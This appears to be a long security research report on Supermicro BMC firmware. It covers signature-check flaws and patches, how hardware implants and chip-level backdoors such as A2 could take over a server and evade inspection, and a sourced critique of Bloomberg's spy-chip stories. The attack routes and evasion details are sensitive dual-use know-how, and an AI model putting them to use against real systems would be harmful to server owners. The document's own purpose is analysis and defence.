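Ivanov's first reservation is that Supermicro did not replace its signing key. The new firmware for both boards contains the same public key as before, so old images still have valid signatures. A new key would make the BMC refuse all of them, whatever their layout. Replacing the key would also help if someone ever stole the old one, though Ivanov does not suggest that anyone has.

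To replace a signing key, the maker must first issue firmware that is signed with the old key and contains the new one, because the BMC checks each update with the key in its current firmware. A server that has missed several updates would have to install that version before any later one. Supermicro already tells some customers to install transition firmware before the January fixes, so its customers have some practice with this.

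Supermicro has had other problems with keys. In 2024 it fixed PKFAIL, a flaw that left some of its products using insecure keys for the main processor's startup code. AMI had generated those keys and supplied them only as an example. Binarly separately found that the X13SEM-F used test keys to check parts of its BMC firmware at startup, and the test keys were still there in September 2025. Supermicro replied that other code checks the image with the proper keys, but Binarly has shown that this other check could fail.

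Ivanov's second reservation is about where the new check runs. The X13SEM-F used to check images in a protected environment, separate from the BMC's main operating system. Supermicro put the new check in the main operating system instead, and Ivanov couldn't determine why. An attacker with root access, meaning full control of that system, might be able to bypass the check.

A BMC administrator can use the functions the maker provides but needs root access to change the software behind them. But flaws that let administrators gain root access are common. In 2026, the red team (in-house attackers) at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, found that an administrator could make the BMC run commands by entering specially crafted text in its email settings. Supermicro warned that this flaw could permanently compromise the BMC. Several of the affected boards are also on Supermicro's January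 list.

Thomas-Krenn-Wiki's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) lists a later flaw, CVE-2026-3821, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. It lets a logged-in attacker run their own code through one of the BMC's command services.

### What an attacker needs first

To use any of the signature flaws, an attacker must have administrative access to the BMC or get an administrator to install a bad image. Supermicro rates the severity of the January flaws at 7.2, partly because of this requirement. It gave the September pair the same score, although The Hacker News (2025) reported 6.6 and 6.4. Supermicro said it knew of no malicious use of either pair. The official record for CVE-2025-12006, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), includes an assessment by CISA, which found no exploitation but rated the technical impact as "total".

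The need for administrative access rules out most outsiders, but factory staff and rack integrators have that access as part of their jobs. Moore found that factory equipment sets the unique password on each newer Supermicro BMC, so the equipment must hold a readable copy at some point. The password is also on a label, so an integrator's employee could log in normally and install altered firmware through the ordinary update page.

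Installing altered firmware also takes less skill than it used to. After Supermicro confirmed the flaws, Binarly published working test images for them, and runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* mentions open-source toolkits for building custom firmware for Supermicro and HPE controllers. Owners can use the images to test their own servers, but attackers can also build on them.

A server that spent 2025 in a warehouse may still have the vulnerable firmware when it reaches the buyer. Installing the January patch stops attackers from using these flaws afterwards, but *iLOBleed* showed that an update may not remove altered firmware already on the server.

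An attacker without a login could try to control where the update comes from, for example by offering a bad image on an unofficial download site. Ivanov recommends downloading firmware only from the maker and comparing the file's hash with the one the maker publishes. This comparison would have caught every altered image described here, because it covers the entire file and doesn't rely on the image's own table. It takes only a few minutes.

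### Routes that avoid the update check

An attacker who can write directly to the BMC's flash chip can bypass the update check. Someone handling the server in transit could do this with a clip, but Moore describes a way that needs no physical access. ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500, two older BMC chips, came with four internal connections switched on. Through these, the host can read and write the BMC's memory and reach the hardware that controls its flash. An attacker needs full rights on the host but no BMC account. Firmware can switch these connections off. Researchers disclosed the problem in January 2019, but affected parts continued to ship for years.

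To catch changes made this way, the BMC has to check its firmware every time it starts. The root of trust, usually code or keys fixed in the chip, begins the check, and everyone has to assume it is correct. It verifies the bootloader, which should verify the kernel, which should verify the remaining programs. If one stage doesn't check the next, an attacker can alter everything after it.

Supermicro advertised a root of trust for the X13SEM-F, but Ivanov found that it verified only the bootloader, so Binarly's altered kernel could run on the board even with the feature on. Ivanov's later post describes changes to the update check but mentions none to the startup check, so altered code that reaches the flash chip without going through the update check might still run.

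### How other makers compare

Dell and HPE also advertise roots of trust built into silicon, so the advertised protections are similar. Researchers have found weaknesses in most of the products they have examined closely, though they have not tested them all the same way.

Moore's talk describes verification failures at five vendors, which he identifies only by letter. His team found only a checksum, a short number that reveals accidental damage, on one vendor's firmware images. A checksum involves no secret, so an attacker who changes the file can recalculate it. Another vendor's BMC read its public key from a file that an attacker could replace. The attacker could then sign altered firmware with their own key, and the BMC would accept it.

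At a third vendor, the checking code had an overflow error. The BMC has to read an uploaded file before it can decide whether the file is genuine, so an attacker can use a malformed file to attack the code that inspects it. NVIDIA's team also found two similar overflows in Supermicro's code for reading uploaded images, which Supermicro disclosed alongside CVE-2024-10237.

Moore's named findings on Dell are mostly about other parts of the system. When a Dell server starts, its iDRAC controller can present virtual disks containing code that the main processor runs before the operating system loads. This gives an attacker who controls iDRAC another route to the host. Moore also found the same secret key, used when setting up servers, in every iDRAC generation from the seventh to the tenth. He rates this as low risk, but it is a useful comparison with Supermicro because a secret shared by every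 unit is hard to protect and replace.

HPE had the clearest failure outside a laboratory, when *iLOBleed* ran on its older iLO 4 controller. Moore's team also used an overflow in iLO 4's remote-login service to recover a server's factory administrator password without logging in. The controller lacked common protections against such errors. HPE has since released iLO 5 and iLO 6, so these cases are weak evidence about the servers a lab would buy today.

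Lenovo's controller protects stored passwords better than Supermicro's. It encrypts them with a key kept in a secure chip on each board, so extracting one board's key doesn't expose the others. Supermicro uses a single key, stored in firmware that anyone can download. But Lenovo's controller has had serious flaws too. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) analyses one that gives an attacker root access to the XCC2 controller.

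Processor makers have made similar mistakes. Google found a weakness in how AMD processors verify signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the chip works. An attacker with administrator rights could load their own microcode. Supermicro passed on an advisory about the flaw to its customers, but it affected servers with these processors regardless of brand, because the check is in the processor itself.

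This evidence doesn't let a buyer rank manufacturers reliably. Supermicro's failed fixes are well documented partly because Binarly kept testing them, and runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* omits the details of many flaws in other makers' controllers. But the Supermicro case shows that a buyer should ask any maker what its startup check covers, whether it blocks old firmware versions and how the maker would replace a signing key.

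A buyer should also ask about files that aren't firmware. Moore found that a BMC from one of the unnamed vendors would restore its settings from an unsigned backup file. An attacker could hide a program in the backup, and the BMC would run it with root access at every start. His team showed that this worked on about four generations of the product and that a reset didn't remove the program. The attack leaves the signed firmware unchanged, so comparing that firmware with the maker's copy wouldn't reveal it.

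## Could a chip added to a motherboard take over a server?

A chip added to a motherboard could almost certainly take over a server, although nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole attack on one. Researchers have shown its main steps separately, and leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) list implants of this general kind. The attack's feasibility doesn't settle whether Chinese spies put chips on Supermicro boards, as Bloomberg alleged in October 2018.

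### The link between a BMC and its flash chip

A BMC reads its software from a separate flash chip every time it starts. *Supermicro X11SSM-F*, a guide from the open-source firmware project coreboot, locates this chip in a corner of one Supermicro board. The data travels to the BMC along a few copper tracks at fairly low speed. A tiny component on one of those tracks could alter a few bits and pass the rest through unchanged, and the BMC would then run software that differs from what the flash chip holds.

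A few bits can be enough to take over a server, because the added chip doesn't have to contain the attacker's software. It could change a setting, or make the BMC fetch its software from somewhere else. The BMC already has a network connection and access to the host. Joe FitzPatrick, who works in hardware security, wrote in Securing Hardware's *hardware implants* that a complete computer the size of a pencil point was still far-fetched, but a part of that size could subvert the rest of the system.

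### What the part needs

An implant needs space, power, a path to the right signals and usually some way to receive commands. Space is the easiest of these. In his December 2018 talk *Modchips of the State*, the firmware researcher Trammell Hudson proposed putting an implant in place of a small resistor on the data line between the flash chip and the BMC. The resistor covers about 1.2 square millimetres, far more than a simple processor requires.

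Getting power and signals to the part is harder. A flash chip of this type normally uses six connections, while a resistor has only two ends, both on the same data line. A part that replaces the resistor has no power supply, timing signal or access to the BMC's requests, so it has to draw power from the data line and infer the rest. Hudson's design could also change data only by turning ones into zeros. An attacker can avoid these problems by giving the part more connections, but then somebody has to change the board's design or add wires that an inspector might see.

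Getting commands to an implant is less of a problem when the attack targets one machine, since the implant can open a way in for software that arrives later, but it is a serious problem when every board in a production run has an implant. FitzPatrick observed that if ten million motherboards all contacted the same server, everyone would notice, and he had no solution. In a well-run data centre, the BMCs also can't reach the internet, so an implant would need extra code to send its traffic through the host.

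### What researchers have shown

Theo Markettos, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, published an early analysis, *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog in October 2018. He did not have the alleged part or the board, and he did not build anything. From Bloomberg's pictures, he identified the board as Supermicro's B1DRi and judged the part to be a six-pin chip measuring about 1 by 2 millimetres. Six pins would be enough for power and four signal wires.

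He then downloaded the board's BMC firmware from Supermicro's website. The file was exactly the size of a common flash chip, which suggested that the factory copied it onto the chip unchanged. He found no signature check that would stop someone from installing altered firmware on this type of BMC. He thought a fairly small change might make the BMC load its operating system over the network if its startup code allowed that, which he called "a substantial if".

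Markettos concluded that the story "seems to pass the sniff test", but admitted that there were few facts and much supposition. A hardware engineer objected in the comments that a part placed on the empty spot in the picture wouldn't connect to the right tracks, and would compete with the real flash chip for the same data line. Markettos replied that a strong enough signal could override the flash chip's, but agreed that the attacker would have to modify the board's layout. Another commenter thought the pictured part was an ordinary radio component, and that the square Markettos took for a silicon chip was a mark showing which way round to fit the part.

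Hudson built an implant from a programmable chip slightly larger than the resistor it was meant to replace. TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200* reports that he connected it to a Supermicro motherboard with external wires. He doesn't say what the implant cost. It made the BMC run a short script during startup that printed a message to show the implant had worked.

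The attack succeeded about half the time in an emulator (software that imitates the BMC), but it seldom worked on the real hardware. Hudson told his audience that it worked there perhaps one time in eight, and later corrected this to about one in 80. At that rate, a BMC that restarted once a month would take more than six years, on average, to run the script once. Hudson called the remaining work a matter of engineering and told reporters that an adversary with money would not find it difficult. He is probably right, but his demonstration shows only that the principle works.

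In 2019, Monta Elkins, of the security firm Foxguard, had a much more reliable target, a Cisco ASA 5505 firewall, which filters network traffic. He soldered a chip 5 millimetres square onto its circuit board. According to TechSpot, he took the chip from a $2 hobby board and used a $150 soldering tool and a $40 microscope. According to Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019), the chip imitated an administrator connected to the firewall's serial port and used the password-recovery feature to create a new administrator account. Elkins says in *Demo of a Nation-State-Style Chipping Attack on Cisco Firewalls* that the attack comes back even after the owner patches the firewall or reinstalls its software.

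A chip 5 millimetres wide seems large enough to be visible, although Sophos News describes such chips as impossible to see. Anyone who opened the case and compared the board with a photograph of a clean one would have a fair chance of spotting it. A firewall also differs from a server's BMC because it sits next to the internet, so the chip could easily signal its presence. But Elkins didn't have to interfere with firmware on its way to a processor, because he found a port that accepted any device connected to it. Servers can have such ports too.

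### Four routes compared

In his 2019 *Supply Chain Security Talk*, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang said that supply-chain attacks can take anywhere from a penny and a few seconds to hundreds of thousands of dollars and months of work. For implants, d'Antoine (2022) estimates in *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* that a chip wired up inside an existing package would cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars, and one in a package hardly bigger than the silicon itself in the middle hundreds of thousands. These figures presumably cover developing the implant, since the chips themselves can cost pennies.

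**Altered firmware** is cheaper than an added chip, and one person can install it. Engineers routinely read and rewrite flash chips, and *Tales from Firmware Camp* describes a team doing so with a free tool before putting its own firmware on a server board. FitzPatrick thought altered BMC firmware could do most of what Bloomberg described, just as stealthily and for far less money, without leaving a physical object behind. In September 2017, a year before the Bloomberg story, he ranked ways someone with physical access could attack a server board. He put rewriting the BMC's flash first, rewriting the main processor's startup code second, and adding a chip third.

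The usual argument for adding a chip anyway is that it survives a firmware update. This matters only if the victim updates its firmware. One commenter on Markettos's article said that most people never update their BMCs, while a cluster administrator said his team always did so before putting a server online. Altered firmware can also survive an update by faking the update, as *iLOBleed* did, and a chip may stop working if the new firmware moves the data the chip was designed to change.

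**Adding a chip** takes few people if they do it while the server is in transit. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment, modifying it and sending it on. Hudson notes that an NSA catalogue included an implant for Dell servers. He argues that intercepting hardware this way suits covert work because the implant is easy to conceal, reaches only its target and is very hard to trace if the victim finds it.

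A factory attack involves more people. Someone has to corrupt a parts supplier, divert a delivery or influence the assembly line, and the boards may then go to thousands of customers, any of whom might find the implant. FitzPatrick wrote that putting malicious hardware in 10,000 systems "starts out as an HR problem". Swapping parts is more ordinary than it sounds, though. One company told Hudson that its assembly contractor was certain to use cheap salvaged components unless the company sent someone to watch. The contractor's motive is money, but an assembly line that lets salvaged parts through could also let through a malicious one.

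Hudson also points out that board factories generally don't know where their products will end up, unless the design is highly customised. This protects an ordinary buyer more than an AI lab. A rack integrator filling a lab's order for several hundred racks knows who the customer is, so an attacker there could reach that lab's machines and hardly anyone else's.

**A changed board design** costs little to draw but probably requires the most accomplices. Factories scan the bare layers of a board, compare them with the design files and then test the electrical connections. An attacker at the factory would have to defeat both checks. Someone on the maker's design team would find it easier, because the factory would compare the board with a file that already contained the change.

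Supermicro's chief executive argued in 2018 that no employee or contractor had unrestricted access to a complete design, and that an outsider without the design could hardly make a part communicate with the BMC. Hudson called the second claim inaccurate, because he had found all he needed in the flash chip's published data sheet. But he agreed that it would be very difficult to tamper with production in a way that affected only a few customers. Hiding a part between the layers of the board is harder still, because workers don't normally solder anything while making the board itself. FitzPatrick adds, in Securing Hardware's *The Big Hack* (2019), that doing so would sharply raise the cost of the board and that quality checks might easily catch it.

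**A change inside a chip** requires the rarest skills. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) had a processor manufactured with a back door. They assumed that the attacker worked at the foundry, received a finished layout, and could not enlarge the chip or move anything on it. The attacker would still have room to add circuitry, because ordinary circuits typically fill only 60 to 70% of the area.

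The added circuit collects a little electric charge whenever a particular wire changes value. In normal use, the wire changes so rarely that the charge leaks away. An attacker's program can make the wire change many times in quick succession, so the charge builds up until the circuit flips the bit that records whether a program has full control of the processor. This gives an ordinary user's program the same powers as the operating system.

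The circuit can be as small as a single logic gate, the basic building block of a chip, and it took up less than 0.08% of the test chip. It worked on all ten chips the team tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. None of the five ordinary benchmark programs triggered it. The team estimated that it used at most half a microwatt, while the whole processor used between 6 and 24 milliwatts.

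The processor was a simple open-source design that the team had laid out themselves, so they knew where to find the wire and the bit they needed. Yang and colleagues expect the change to be easier to make and harder to detect in a modern server processor, but they didn't build one. An attacker would also need a way to run a program on the victim's machine. But a circuit that waits for a trigger doesn't need to contact the attacker, so it avoids the problem FitzPatrick raised of ten million boards all doing so.

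### What each route leaves to find

| | By eye | By X-ray | By electrical test | By reading the flash chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added chip | Sometimes visible beside a photograph of a clean board | Often visible if it poses as a simple part | Detectable if it disturbs the circuit | Nothing |
| Altered firmware | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Altered code, if the buyer has the maker's copy |
| Changed board design | Extra tracks or parts on the surface | Buried tracks and parts | Extra connections, if the tester has the true design | Nothing |
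| Change inside a chip | Nothing | Nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing |

Looking for an added chip by eye produces many false alarms. Manufacturers leave empty spots on a board so they can fit different parts later, and the printed labels don't always match what is there. Hudson recounts that d'Antoine and the firm River Loop Security took apart a Supermicro board and found a component on a test point. X-rays showed it was a harmless inductor.

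X-rays can distinguish a real resistor from a chip disguised as one, but they are less useful when the implant is inside a package that ought to contain a chip. According to d'Antoine, an extra layer of silicon there hardly shows from above, and getting a useful side view requires removing the package from the board. Thorough inspection also takes so much labour that few buyers could do it for more than a handful of machines. In one assessment, d'Antoine's team counted about 76 components that probably contained active circuitry on each motherboard and took about 950 X-ray images per board. Inspectors with 10 to 15 years' experience analysed every image twice.

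Reading the flash chip is a good check for altered firmware, but it would miss an implant like Hudson's because the stored data is correct. Measuring the signals as they leave the flash chip during startup would also miss it, since the change happens further along the track. Detecting the implant requires measuring the signals at the BMC's contacts, which are underneath the BMC. Replacing the flash chip with one programmed in-house, as some high-security sites do, wouldn't remove the implant either.

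To detect changes inside a chip, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest taking a random sample of chips, stripping each one layer by layer and scanning it with an electron microscope. This destroys the sample, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers. The buyer also needs a trustworthy design to compare the scans with. Baker and colleagues think searching a small area might reveal even a change like A2. Yang and colleagues are more doubtful because the malicious gate looks almost identical to the others, though they also suggest concentrating on the area around security-critical bits.

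Functional testing doesn't fill the gap. Yang and colleagues explain in their slides that inspection tends to catch large additions and testing tends to catch small ones that are always active. Their own addition was small and stayed dormant. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes building a detector into the processor, but a buyer would have to rely on the chip's designer to include it.

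### Where verified boot helps

Newer BMCs use verified boot, which checks the signature on at least some of their firmware at every start. This can defeat an implant that reading the flash chip would miss, because the BMC checks the data it receives. If a part on the track has altered signed code, the signature no longer matches and the BMC should refuse to run it.

A signature check protects only the data it covers. Hudson changed the settings area rather than the bootloader, partly because some BMCs already checked the bootloader's signature. The BMC writes to the settings area in normal use, so the maker can't sign its contents in advance. Ivanov found that the startup check on Supermicro's X13SEM-F covered only the bootloader, so an implant on that board could in principle have altered the kernel as well as the settings.

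An implant might also exploit the gap between checking a program and running it, which bunnie studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* describes. If a BMC reads its flash once to check the signature and again to run the code, an implant might leave the first reading alone and alter the second. A BMC can prevent this by copying the code into its own protected memory, then checking and running that copy. A separate security chip that inspects the flash before the BMC starts may face the same problem, depending on whether the implant sits between the flash and the security chip.

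Some implants don't alter firmware. Hudson found that a server board from another large maker had console pins that gave anyone connected to them full control of the BMC without a password. An implant on those pins would work much as Elkins's did on the firewall, and every signature would still be valid because the BMC would be running the maker's own software. The remedy is to lock or remove the console. FitzPatrick describes another implant that could attach to unused high-speed connections and read the host's memory directly. The main defence is a properly configured IOMMU.

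Verified boot is least effective against a change inside the BMC's own processor. That processor performs the signature check, and a circuit like the one in A2 could stay inactive until the check had passed.

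## Did Chinese spies plant chips on Supermicro motherboards?

Chinese spies probably didn't plant chips on Supermicro motherboards on the scale that Bloomberg Businessweek alleged in October 2018, although outsiders can't rule out a small operation against a few targets. Bloomberg's reporters had many sources, but they published no photograph of a spy chip or an altered board, and the companies they named denied the story in detail. The best-supported incident in the same reporters' 2021 follow-up was a malicious download.

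### What Bloomberg alleged in 2018

On 4 October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported that a unit of China's People's Liberation Army had put tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards during manufacture. A person briefed on the evidence told them that US spy agencies had traced the chips to four subcontracting factories that made boards for Supermicro. Middlemen supposedly asked for changes to the board designs and offered bribes. According to one official, China wanted long-term access to company secrets and sensitive government networks.

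In this account, the chips were discovered because Amazon was thinking of buying Elemental, a company whose servers contained Supermicro boards. In late spring 2015, Elemental sent several servers to a security firm in Ontario, Canada. The firm's testers found a chip on the motherboards, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that wasn't in the original design. US investigators concluded that the attack had affected almost 30 companies, including a major bank and government contractors. Amazon supposedly found more chips in a Beijing data centre. One person who had seen pictures said that some were thin enough to fit between the layers of a board.

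Apple was the other main victim. Three senior insiders said that Apple had found malicious chips on Supermicro boards in the summer of 2015. Another person said that odd network activity and firmware problems had led Apple to the chips. Two of the insiders said Apple had told the FBI, and one said the company began removing all its Supermicro servers a few weeks later.

Bloomberg had 17 sources, all anonymous. In a statement that Fortune (2018) printed, Bloomberg said they had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". That wording is broad enough that one of the 17 could have confirmed only that the FBI was investigating Supermicro.

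Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware researcher, later sorted the article's claims by source for Securing Hardware. Eleven of the 17 sources are fairly easy to categorize: six current or former national security officials, three people at Apple and two at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Four of the officials said that Apple was a victim. But Bloomberg attributed most of the physical detail to people it described only as familiar with some part of the matter. One had read a security contractor's report for Amazon, and another had seen photographs and X-rays in a later report. FitzPatrick concluded that one or two people had supplied nearly all the substantive information about the chips. His conclusion is partly guesswork, because he couldn't tell the anonymous sources apart.

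Five days after the first story, Bloomberg published a second, about a Supermicro server at an unnamed US telecoms company. This time the alleged implant was in the Ethernet connector, the socket for the network cable. The source, Yossi Appleboum, spoke on the record. The same day, ServeTheHome, a site that reviews servers, published an article with Appleboum about how Bloomberg was using his research against Supermicro.

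FitzPatrick thought the follow-up offered little proof. It cited a metal housing around the socket as a sign of tampering, but such housings are ordinary shielding. Many Ethernet sockets also contain small magnetic parts that protect the equipment from high voltages on the cable. A few months earlier, people had mistaken similar parts for a back door in the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. Even if Appleboum was right, his account wouldn't confirm that the rice-sized chips existed, because he had found a different device in a different place.

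### What the companies and agencies denied

Apple (2018) replied on the day the first story came out. It said it had never found malicious chips, "hardware manipulations" or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, which is broader than a denial about Supermicro alone. It also said it had never been in contact with the FBI or any other agency about such an incident, knew of no FBI investigation and was under no gag order. Apple disputed details it could check against its own records. Bloomberg had linked the servers to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but Apple said Siri had never run on Supermicro servers. It said Topsy, the search business that did use them, had about 2,000, not the 7,000 Bloomberg had reported.

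This wording left some questions open. emptywheel (2018), a national security blog, asked whether, at the time of the alleged attack, Apple already ran the server checks it described, and why it had stopped buying from Supermicro. Apple could also report only what it had found, and it might have missed a well-designed implant.

A few days later, George Stathakopoulos, Apple's vice-president for information security, repeated the denial in a letter to committees of Congress. According to Reuters, he wrote that Apple's tools continuously scanned for the outgoing traffic such chips would produce and had found none. SecurityWeek reports that he also complained that Bloomberg had given Apple only "vague secondhand accounts" when asked for specifics. Gizmodo quotes a similar complaint from an engineer who took part in Apple's internal search: "We were given nothing. No hardware. No chips. No emails."

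AWS's chief information security officer, Steve Schmidt, denied in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that Amazon had ever found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards in its own or Elemental's systems, or that it had worked with the government on an investigation. Amazon commissioned one outside security review of Elemental before buying the company. Schmidt wrote that the reviewers recommended some fixes but identified no problem with chips, and that Bloomberg had never seen their report.

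A source had told Bloomberg that Amazon sold the hardware in Beijing to its Chinese partner, Sinnet, to "hack off the diseased limb". Schmidt replied that Sinnet had owned the data centres from the start, and that new Chinese regulations required the transfer of the equipment. CRN's *AWS CEO Jassy* reports that Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, called for a retraction.

Supermicro said it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had reported one. OVH, a web host that builds its own servers, many with Supermicro boards, also investigated and found no tampering, according to ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions*. ServeTheHome suspected that OVH was the unnamed web host whose executive Bloomberg had quoted, but couldn't confirm it.

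Government agencies supported the companies, some more firmly than others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said it had "no reason to doubt the detailed assessments made by AWS and Apple", according to Lincoln Daily News' *UK cyber security agency backs Apple, Amazon China hack denials*. The NCSC didn't mention Supermicro or the other companies. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made a similar statement on 6 October about all the companies named in the story, according to MacRumors' *Department of Homeland Security Has 'No Reason to Doubt' Apple's Denial* (2018). Neither agency claimed to have inspected any servers.

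DHS went further at a Senate hearing on 10 October, where its secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, testified that the department had no evidence to support the article. DHS later repeated this in a written answer to senators. At the same hearing, FBI director Christopher Wray said "Be careful what you read". When a senator pressed him on whether the story was accurate, he cited the FBI's practice of neither confirming nor denying investigations. CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’* reports that Rob Joyce of the NSA said the same day that government investigators had so far found nothing to support the story.

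*DHS and GCHQ join the China spy BS brigade*, an article on Telecoms.com, argued that the story could still be true because neither the CIA nor the White House had rejected it. But Dan Coats, who oversaw the CIA as director of national intelligence, said he had seen no evidence of tampering with Supermicro's products.

### What the Nardello investigation tested

In October 2018, Supermicro commissioned an outside firm to look for malicious hardware on its boards. On 11 December, it told customers that the review had found no malicious chips, but it didn't name the firm. Menn (2018) identified the firm as Nardello & Co, a global investigations company, in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*.

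According to Supermicro (2018), the investigators examined and ran functional tests on a representative sample of boards, including the type in Bloomberg's pictures, boards that companies in the article had purchased, and newer boards. They found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware".

Supermicro paid for this work. Its letter gives neither the number of boards examined nor the methods used, so outsiders can't judge how small or how rare an implant the investigators could have missed. If one board in 20 had an implant, a random sample of 100 boards would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one. If the rate were one in 1,000, the sample would have about a 90% chance of including none.

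The result is therefore reasonable evidence against tampering across whole production runs, but it provides almost no evidence against tampering with a few selected machines. The functional tests add little evidence in either case, because a competent attacker would leave the server working normally.

### FitzPatrick's hypothetical examples

FitzPatrick was one of the few people Bloomberg named in its 2018 article. He knew nothing about the alleged attack, but had spent a long time explaining to Robertson how hardware implants work in principle. He expected to learn from the article how the attack had worked. But he told the *Risky Business* podcast that the technical details seemed to come from his own explanations and from demonstration devices he had built for a conference two years earlier. In the part of the interview that Gruber (2018) transcribed, he said he was surprised that "100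 percent of what I described was confirmed by sources".

In September 2018, Robertson told FitzPatrick that the chip looked like a signal amplifier or a coupler, and asked what a coupler was. FitzPatrick sent him a link to one in an electronics catalogue. According to 9to5Mac, FitzPatrick told the podcast that this exact part appeared in all the story's images. If so, the images were only illustrations, and nobody could learn from them the implant's size or number of pins, which Theo Markettos had tried to work out in his early analysis.

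FitzPatrick had also warned Robertson before publication that the story didn't make sense to him, because altered BMC firmware would do the same job more cheaply. He suggested innocent explanations for what the sources might have seen. For example, manufacturers often put two pieces of silicon in one package, and an experienced observer could mistake the second for an implant.

Bloomberg replied that FitzPatrick was not one of its 17 primary sources and that the article made clear that his quotation described a hypothetical attack. It said sources with "direct knowledge of the compromised Supermicro hardware" had described and confirmed how the implant worked.

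Bloomberg may be right that its sources used similar terms, since there are a limited number of ways to attack a BMC. But a source who isn't an engineer can easily give a sincere "yes" when a reporter reads out an explanation learned from one expert. FitzPatrick saw an early draft of the paragraph on how the chips worked, which quoted him and did not mention any people familiar with the chips. The published version attributed the explanation to two such people, and he suspects that they merely approved wording that Bloomberg showed them. This considerably weakens the technical description. It has less bearing on whether investigators were looking into Supermicro, which the officials among the sources could have known without understanding the hardware.

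### The infected driver at Apple

Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused its story with a previously reported 2016 incident, in which Apple found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in one of its labs. (A driver is software that lets the operating system control a piece of hardware.) Apple concluded that the infection was accidental and that nobody had targeted the company.

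Others describe the incident differently. FitzPatrick refers to malware in BMC firmware, and the security researcher Matt Tait refers to a bad firmware update from Supermicro. In all these versions, the problem was malicious software, not a part added to the board.

The dates don't match, because Bloomberg put Apple's discovery in 2015. But the incident could easily have started a rumour that Apple had found something malicious inside a Supermicro server. FitzPatrick thinks it may also have finally made Apple drop Supermicro as a supplier, which would explain why Apple removed the servers. It is harder to explain how three senior people at Apple could all have been mistaken. FitzPatrick answers that employees of a large company often don't know what other departments have found, so the three may have been repeating what they had heard.

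### The 2021 sequel

On 12 February 2021, Robertson and Riley published a longer report, for which they had spoken to more than 50 people. They described other incidents over about a decade, only some of which involved added chips. They neither added to their claims about Apple and Amazon nor withdrew them.

The earliest case was at the US Defense Department, which in 2010 supposedly found thousands of servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that handle startup. Six unnamed former officials told Bloomberg that part of this code was in a section that workers associated with Supermicro had customised. Servers from different factories had the same code, which suggested that someone had added it at the design stage. In 2018, Bloomberg had instead reported that the tampering happened at subcontractors.

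If the officials were right, this was altered firmware on a chip that belonged on the board. Yet the trade publication DCD summarised it as a case of "secret chips", which shows how easily altered firmware can be misreported as a malicious chip.

The second incident was at Intel, where a Supermicro server began communicating in 2014 with APT 17, a hacking group that the security firm FireEye attributes to the Chinese government. The server had just received a firmware patch from Supermicro's update site. The firmware itself was clean, but the ZIP file it came in also contained malware. Intel found a second infected server a few months later. Two steel companies outside the US reportedly received compromised firmware from the same site, in 2015 and 2018.

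Bloomberg relied here on accounts of a presentation by Intel's investigators. Pixel Envy's *Supermicrofragilisticexpialidocious*, a commentary by a technology blogger, found no sign that the reporters had seen the presentation themselves. But this is the one incident that Supermicro partly acknowledges. Supermicro (2021) said that an Intel employee had raised a question many years earlier, and that it couldn't verify the problem but took precautions anyway. It also said it had replaced the update site with one that used HTTPS. Without HTTPS, anyone who controls part of the network between the site and the customer can replace a file in transit, so the attackers may not have needed to break into Supermicro.

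The claims about added chips came largely from people who had been warned about them. Executives at ten companies and a municipal utility told Bloomberg that the FBI had briefed them about Supermicro. Mukul Kumar, a former chief security officer of the chip designer Altera, was among those who gave their names. Wccftech quotes him recalling an unclassified briefing in 2015 about a chip that was "calling home" to China. None of the 11 organisations told Bloomberg that it had found such a chip in its own servers.

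Other named sources relayed what they had heard. Mike Janke, a venture capitalist, said that two security companies he advises had examined tampered boards for the government and shared some details with him. His account comes closest to physical evidence, but he didn't name the companies. Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, said a colleague had told him in October 2018 about an extra component on Supermicro boards. Pixel Envy points out that Bloomberg's first story appeared that month, so the colleague may have been describing that story.

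Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, said US Air Force officials had warned him about a chip "blended into the trace on a multilayered board", a trace being one of the board's copper tracks. A commenter on the Schneier on Security post *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* objected that a chip needs more than one connection and that putting one inside a trace would disturb the signals. The officials may have described something more sensible than Quinn remembered.

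Bloomberg quoted one document, but it was about Lenovo. At a 2010 trial, a former manager of a US Marine network centre in Iraq testified that Lenovo laptops had "a chip encrypted on the motherboard" that sent data to China. The phrase makes no technical sense, and Pixel Envy assumes he meant "embedded". Three former officials supported his account. The testimony might show that US officials already worried about added chips, but it isn't evidence about Supermicro.

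The sequel did persuade Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert who had rejected the 2018 story. After reading Quinn's account, he wrote, "I seem to have been wrong." In the comments, he added that he knew independently that the Defense Department believed in the threat and was funding research against it. That is stronger evidence for the general danger than for these particular incidents.

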